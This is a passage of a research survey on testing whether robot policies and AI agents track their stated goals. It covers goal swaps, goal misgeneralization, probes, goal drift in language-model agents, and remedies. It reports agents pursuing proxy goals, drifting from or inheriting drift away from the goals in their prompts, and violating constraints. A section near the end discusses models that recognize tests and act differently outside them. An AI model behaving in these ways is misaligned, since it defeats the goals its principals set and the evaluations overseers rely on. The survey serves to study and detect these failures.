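The swap should then put the goal and the cue in conflict, in both directions, and include runs with the original goal so the experimenter can calculate T. Recording which object the robot approaches distinguishes defaults from other failures. Moving the cue while holding the goal fixed helps identify what causes a default. If the policy follows the new goals, a small attention share is no reason to doubt that it tracks them in those scenes.

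Internal measures are most useful when applied to the scenes where a policy failed a swap. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 and π0.5 both usually missed a moved object, but cutting the direct route helped only π0.5. In π0, the object's name did not direct attention to its new position, so the cut could do little. In π0.5, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. Neither change helped π0.5 reach the BBQ sauce, whose name had not reliably directed attention to the right object.

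## How the measures fail under distribution shift

Every result so far covers only the states and goals that the experimenters tried. A policy may follow its goal in those cases and ignore it in others. It may also follow its goal everywhere but fail a test because the test was too unlike its training.

### Three kinds of shift

Let p(s,g) be how often state s and goal g occurred together in training. A test can depart from training in three ways:

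| Shift | In training | At the fork | On a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states | p(s) = 0 | A room with another layout | The camera or an object has moved |
| New goals | p(g) = 0 | "Stop at the fork" | An instruction says which end of a carrot to grasp |
| New pairings | p(s) and p(g) are positive, but p(s,g) is zero or very small | The goal is left and the right lamp is lit | A known scene comes with an instruction from another scene |

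Many goal swaps on LIBERO test new pairings of state and goal. There is no sharp line between new and familiar states, because no two camera images are identical and the distinction depends on which states the network treats as similar.

The familiar-only follower shows why it matters which shift a test covers. Suppose an experimenter tests it in 300 familiar rooms, with every combination of lamp and goal, and it goes to the stated side each time. For rooms drawn in the same way, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. In unfamiliar rooms, T is 0. If 80% of the rooms in a new building are unfamiliar, T averages 20 points there instead of 100. More tests in familiar rooms would tighten the 1% limit without changing the 20-point average. Patching and probing in familiar rooms could also miss the problem, because whatever makes the policy turn left in unfamiliar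 rooms may never become active in familiar ones.

### Goal misgeneralization

The best-known experiments on new states used agents with no goal input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training. In the test levels, it was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach, and the agent generally ran past it to the end.

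The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills and lost only the goal. But it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so the coin must have had some influence on its behavior. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. Weakening the correlation does not always prevent the failure. In a maze where the cheese could be anywhere within a region at the top right, agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

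Internal readings could have misled the experimenters about what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. Its training also produced a critic, a network output that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to states next to the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, even though the critic's values suggested that the wall was its goal.

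*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it can quickly be tuned to achieve it. One agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot competently and kept losing points.

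Shah and colleagues also describe a shift that the agent itself causes. In a grid with apples, monsters and protective shields, an agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. In another case, they gave a language model ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown values each. When an expression had no unknowns, the model generated questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

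Later work looked for regularities in what such agents pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape, some on two different objects in succession. They then let each agent choose between objects in 276 pairings. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

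Shape usually mattered more than color in these experiments. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line followed color rather than shape, preferring a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The cue an agent follows evidently depends on the particular features, so an experimenter cannot assume it will be the same in the next environment.

### What past behavior can rule out

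Brown and Young could observe their agents in the new mazes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could conclude without doing so. They assume that:

- the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment;
- the model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment;
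- the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model;
- the observer sees the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, along with the decisions and their consequences.

In the new environment, something fixes a variable Z at the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d has a higher expected utility under every causal model that fits the observations. When utility Y is 0 or 1 and the agent has no further context, the smallest possible advantage of d over d* is

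P_d(z, Y=1) + P_d*(z, Y=0) − 1.

The first term is the probability of observing both Z = z and a utility of 1 after decision d. If no d makes the sum positive, the observer cannot rule out d*.

Suppose that a share q of the observed rooms at the fork have red walls, and that in every observed room, going to the stated side gives a utility of 1 and going to the other side gives 0. In a building where someone has painted every wall red, the smallest possible advantage of the stated side is then 2q − 1, so the observer can rule out a wrong turn only if more than half of the observed rooms were red. The bound is this low because the agent may believe that the rooms that weren't red would give different utilities if someone painted them red, and nothing in its past behavior contradicts that.

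Observing the agent in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables can tighten the bound. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, no amount of data on its past behavior can rule out any decision.

For a stated goal, the assumption about utility is the hardest to accept, because it presupposes what the experimenter wants to find out. The lamp-follower acts as if its utility were reaching the lit side, so an observer who recorded arrivals at the stated side would be measuring the wrong variable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point. The bounds take the utility as given and fixed, but an agent may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

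Bellot and colleagues consider agents with a proxy goal. In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, and the new environment fixes the patients' blood pressure. Even when the observer knows the utility, the two lower bounds are −0.4 and −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the observed utility is satisfied, the bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about the proxy, both are −1, the lowest possible value.

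These are worst cases, and a real agent may be much more regular, as Brown and Young's agents were. But because they are possible, extrapolating from a test of goal tracking always relies on some assumption about the agent that the test did not check.

### Swaps in unfamiliar scenes

A goal swap can understate goal tracking if the policy cannot act in the test scene. *LIBERO-Plus* varied LIBERO along seven dimensions while keeping each task the same. The table gives success rates in percent for four of these dimensions.

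| Policy | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

From a new starting pose, π0 completes the original task in only 6.6% of episodes. If an experimenter swapped the goal from that pose and counted completed tasks, a policy no more skilled than π0 might have a following rate of about 7% even if it always pursued the new goal. Running the original goal from the same pose would show that the low rate is weak evidence that the policy ignores its goal.

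In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the target object by increasing distances. The success of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero soon after the displacement passed 0.2 units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. When they removed the object, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. This is much like the replays of recorded positions that Grant and colleagues produced by patching.

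A policy can also fail at a new goal whose parts are familiar. The policy that Zhou and colleagues tested could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two. They attribute this to a lack of task understanding. Whatever the cause, the policy carried out each task on request, so the failure is not evidence that it ignores instructions.

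Passing a test under shift can be equally ambiguous. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions lowered performance less than most other changes, which could mean that the policies understood the new wording or that they hardly used the instruction. Tests with blank and replaced instructions supported the second explanation. Scores on the benchmark have since risen, and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of episodes overall and 91.2% of those with reworded instructions. But a reworded instruction still describes the task that belongs to the scene, so a policy that ignored language could also pass.

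### Averages, baselines and probes

Action-goal information is an average over states, so it changes with the states in the sample. With independent goals, the familiar-only follower has 1 bit in familiar rooms and 0 bits in unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the sampled rooms are unfamiliar, the average is 0.98 bits, about what a slightly noisy follower would have. If 80% are unfamiliar, it is 0.2 bits. Reweighting the sample can correct for rooms that are rare in it, but not for rooms that are missing. Average gradients have the same limitation. A sample can easily miss important states. For example, Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes, and recordings of those episodes would contain hardly any states without monsters.

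An attribution baseline may lie outside the training data. When *LIBERO-Plus* replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success was close to zero. When only the outside camera was black, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. An attribution that used the all-black baseline would credit the images with nearly all of the success, but it would not separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by an input the policies had never encountered.

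The measured effect of an instruction also depends on the baseline. Replacing the instruction with an empty string reduced SmolVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Object to zero, but when Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with meaningless letters, their robot moved almost exactly as before. With these baselines, the instruction would appear to account for all of SmolVLA's success but almost none of the other robot's behavior. Using another valid instruction as the baseline avoids this, but an instruction that is valid in one scene may name an object that is absent from the next.

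A probe can lose its accuracy while the policy still works. Suppose a layer of the follower holds two numbers, g + r and r, where g is 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and r is 0 in familiar rooms and 2 in unfamiliar ones. Later layers subtract the second number from the first to recover g, so the policy follows its goal everywhere. A linear probe trained in familiar rooms gains nothing by using the second number, which is always 0 there. In an unfamiliar room the first number is 3 or 1, both positive, so a probe that uses only that number always answers "right" and is correct half the time.

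A probe can also detect a goal that the policy doesn't pursue. Jiang and colleagues could decode the requested object almost perfectly from policies that usually went for another one. In CoinRun, a probe trained on ordinary levels could seem to locate the coin by locating the end of the level. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They were studying how an agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes.

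### Instructions about how to act

Swapping one known task for another does not show whether a policy can follow a new kind of instruction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, distinguish instructions about *what* to do, such as putting a carrot on a plate, from instructions about *how* to do it, such as grasping the carrot by its green end. They tested five VLAs in a simulator, including two designed to follow instructions more reliably.

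For each failed episode, a vision-language model watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The experimenters then reran the episode from the same starting state in three ways: with the correction added to the instruction, with a reversed version of the correction added, and with nothing added but a different random seed. The table shows the percentage of failed episodes that succeeded when rerun.

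| Models | Failed episodes | New seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two designed to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The corrected runs kept the seed that had already failed, so the comparison with a new seed partly reflects luck. The reversed correction is the better control, and the correction was not significantly better than its reverse for any of the five models. Bad advice is an unlikely explanation, since 44 of the 50 corrections that Park and colleagues checked by hand fitted the actual failure. How much attention the models gave the corrections did not predict whether they benefited.

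Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. A demonstration usually has one instruction throughout, while the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object, so the network can use language merely to identify the task. Liu and colleagues' finding that labels like "Task 5" worked as well as sentences on LIBERO-Long fits this explanation.

To test whether the training data limited goal sensitivity, Park and colleagues kept the demonstrations and added a sentence about the robot's movement to each segment, 272,662 sentences in all. After this training, the robot's path shifted in the direction of the correction, compared with its path under the reversed correction, in about 84% of episodes. The figure was about 53% for models trained equally long on the original instructions, where chance is 50%. So the original data had been limiting goal sensitivity, at least for directions.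 The new sentences changed both what the instructions described and how often they changed, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

The gain did not extend to other instructions about how to act. In a new benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, a policy could tell only from the instruction which side to approach from, which end of an object to grasp or where on a towel to place it. When the models with the new training succeeded at grasping, they used the requested end 35% of the time, and when they succeeded at placing, they chose the requested half 44% of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would score about 50% on both. In the approach task, every successful episode of every model went over an invisible barrier that the instruction had warned about. Most of the added training sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects or sides to approach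 from. A test that measured only directions would have shown a large improvement in instruction following and missed these failures.

### Drift over long episodes

A language-model agent produces much of its own context, so a long episode can take it into states unlike those at the start. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. Its system prompt told it either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, and news articles and messages from colleagues pushed it toward the other goal without instructing it to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share in a run with it. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

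With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in all cases. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Most agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, and they were more likely to keep their old stocks than to buy new ones of the wrong kind.

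Context length was not the main cause of the drift, since agents mostly drifted much less when a single long message of repeated text replaced the first phase. When the experimenters instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew, which suggests they were continuing the pattern in their context. Arike and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

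*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the portfolio test with newer models. Under pressure alone, all except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Starting every test with a fresh context would not have revealed this inherited drift.

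They also swapped the goal itself, changing the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually did. Results on one test did not reliably predict results on another. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B kept to the prompt more often than the Gemini models, even though they had done better in several drift tests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging current agents.

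Other long-episode tests point to different failures that a single drift score would combine. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that performance fell much more when users revised their requests during a conversation than in conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions. In function-calling tasks, a common error was putting the new value in the wrong place, which neither follows the new goal nor defaults to the old one. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents violate some system prompt constraints far more readily than others, so a swap should be run in both directions here too.

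The stated goal can disappear from the input. Agents that work for hours periodically replace their context with a summary, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites evidence that constraints set by the user are often lost when this happens. It argues that most benchmarks don't reveal the problem, because their objective never changes and the agent can reread its own files.

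### Policies that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave like the familiar-only follower, with tests as the familiar rooms. It could follow every swapped goal during evaluation, giving a T of 100 points, and do something else afterward. Adding more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. It can happen whenever tests have features that ordinary tasks lack and the model's behavior depends on them, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. Goal swaps are especially prone to this problem because they create odd combinations of goal and situation. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to face goals as starkly opposed, or pressure as explicit and persistent, as those in their simulation. Starting from real work can make a test less conspicuous. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of 57 long coding sessions at several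 points and tested how models behaved when they continued from each one. It measured changes in persona, but an experimenter could use the same method to present two different goals from the same snapshot. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the new goal might still look out of place.

### Remedies and what they leave uncovered

The simplest remedy is to train on more varied situations. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped considerably in CoinRun, and *LIBERO-Plus* fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its overall success rate on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With moved cameras, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training data varied along the same dimensions as the test, so these gains do not show how the policy would handle kinds of change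 missing from the training data.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change which situations training emphasizes. At the fork, the lamp-follower's average success in training is only 0.05 below the maximum, so training that stops within 0.05 of the best average may stop at this policy. *Regret* is the gap between a policy's result and the best possible result in the same situation. The lamp-follower's regret is 1 in rooms where the lamp and the goal conflict. An adversary that picks the rooms with the most regret will pick these, so training would not stop at the lamp-follower. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average result on any mixture of the situations available to the adversary. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this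 type were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes learned the wrong goal. The guarantee requires a correct reward in the rare situations, and it doesn't cover situations that the adversary could not produce. If the unfamiliar rooms are among these, the familiar-only follower has no regret in any room the adversary can pick.

An agent may be able to learn from new situations even if nobody can supply rewards for them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent continued learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward information, and then pursued the coin. This method requires access to the new levels in advance. An agent can ask a supervisor for help without that access, but Trinh and Nguyen found that it may not notice in time that it needs help.

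Better test sets can reveal a failure even where training cannot prevent it. Crossing goals with cues, so that each goal is tested with each cue, covers only the cues the experimenter has thought of. For example, crossing goals with lamps would not reveal that a policy followed the color of the floor. Holding out some cues or scenes until the end gives a fairer estimate of how the policy will behave with new ones of the same type, but a policy tested on ten held-out kitchens may still fail in a workshop.

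Shifts can also combine. *LIBERO-Plus* applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that they did more harm together than expected from their separate effects. For example, if one change preserves 60% of successes and another preserves 80%, the two together would preserve 48% if their effects were independent, but the true figure would tend to be lower. LIBERO-PRO allows most of its changes to be combined, but to keep every test feasible, it never combines a new task with another change. Its scores therefore don't show whether a policy that follows a new goal in a familiar scene would still follow it after the furniture had moved.
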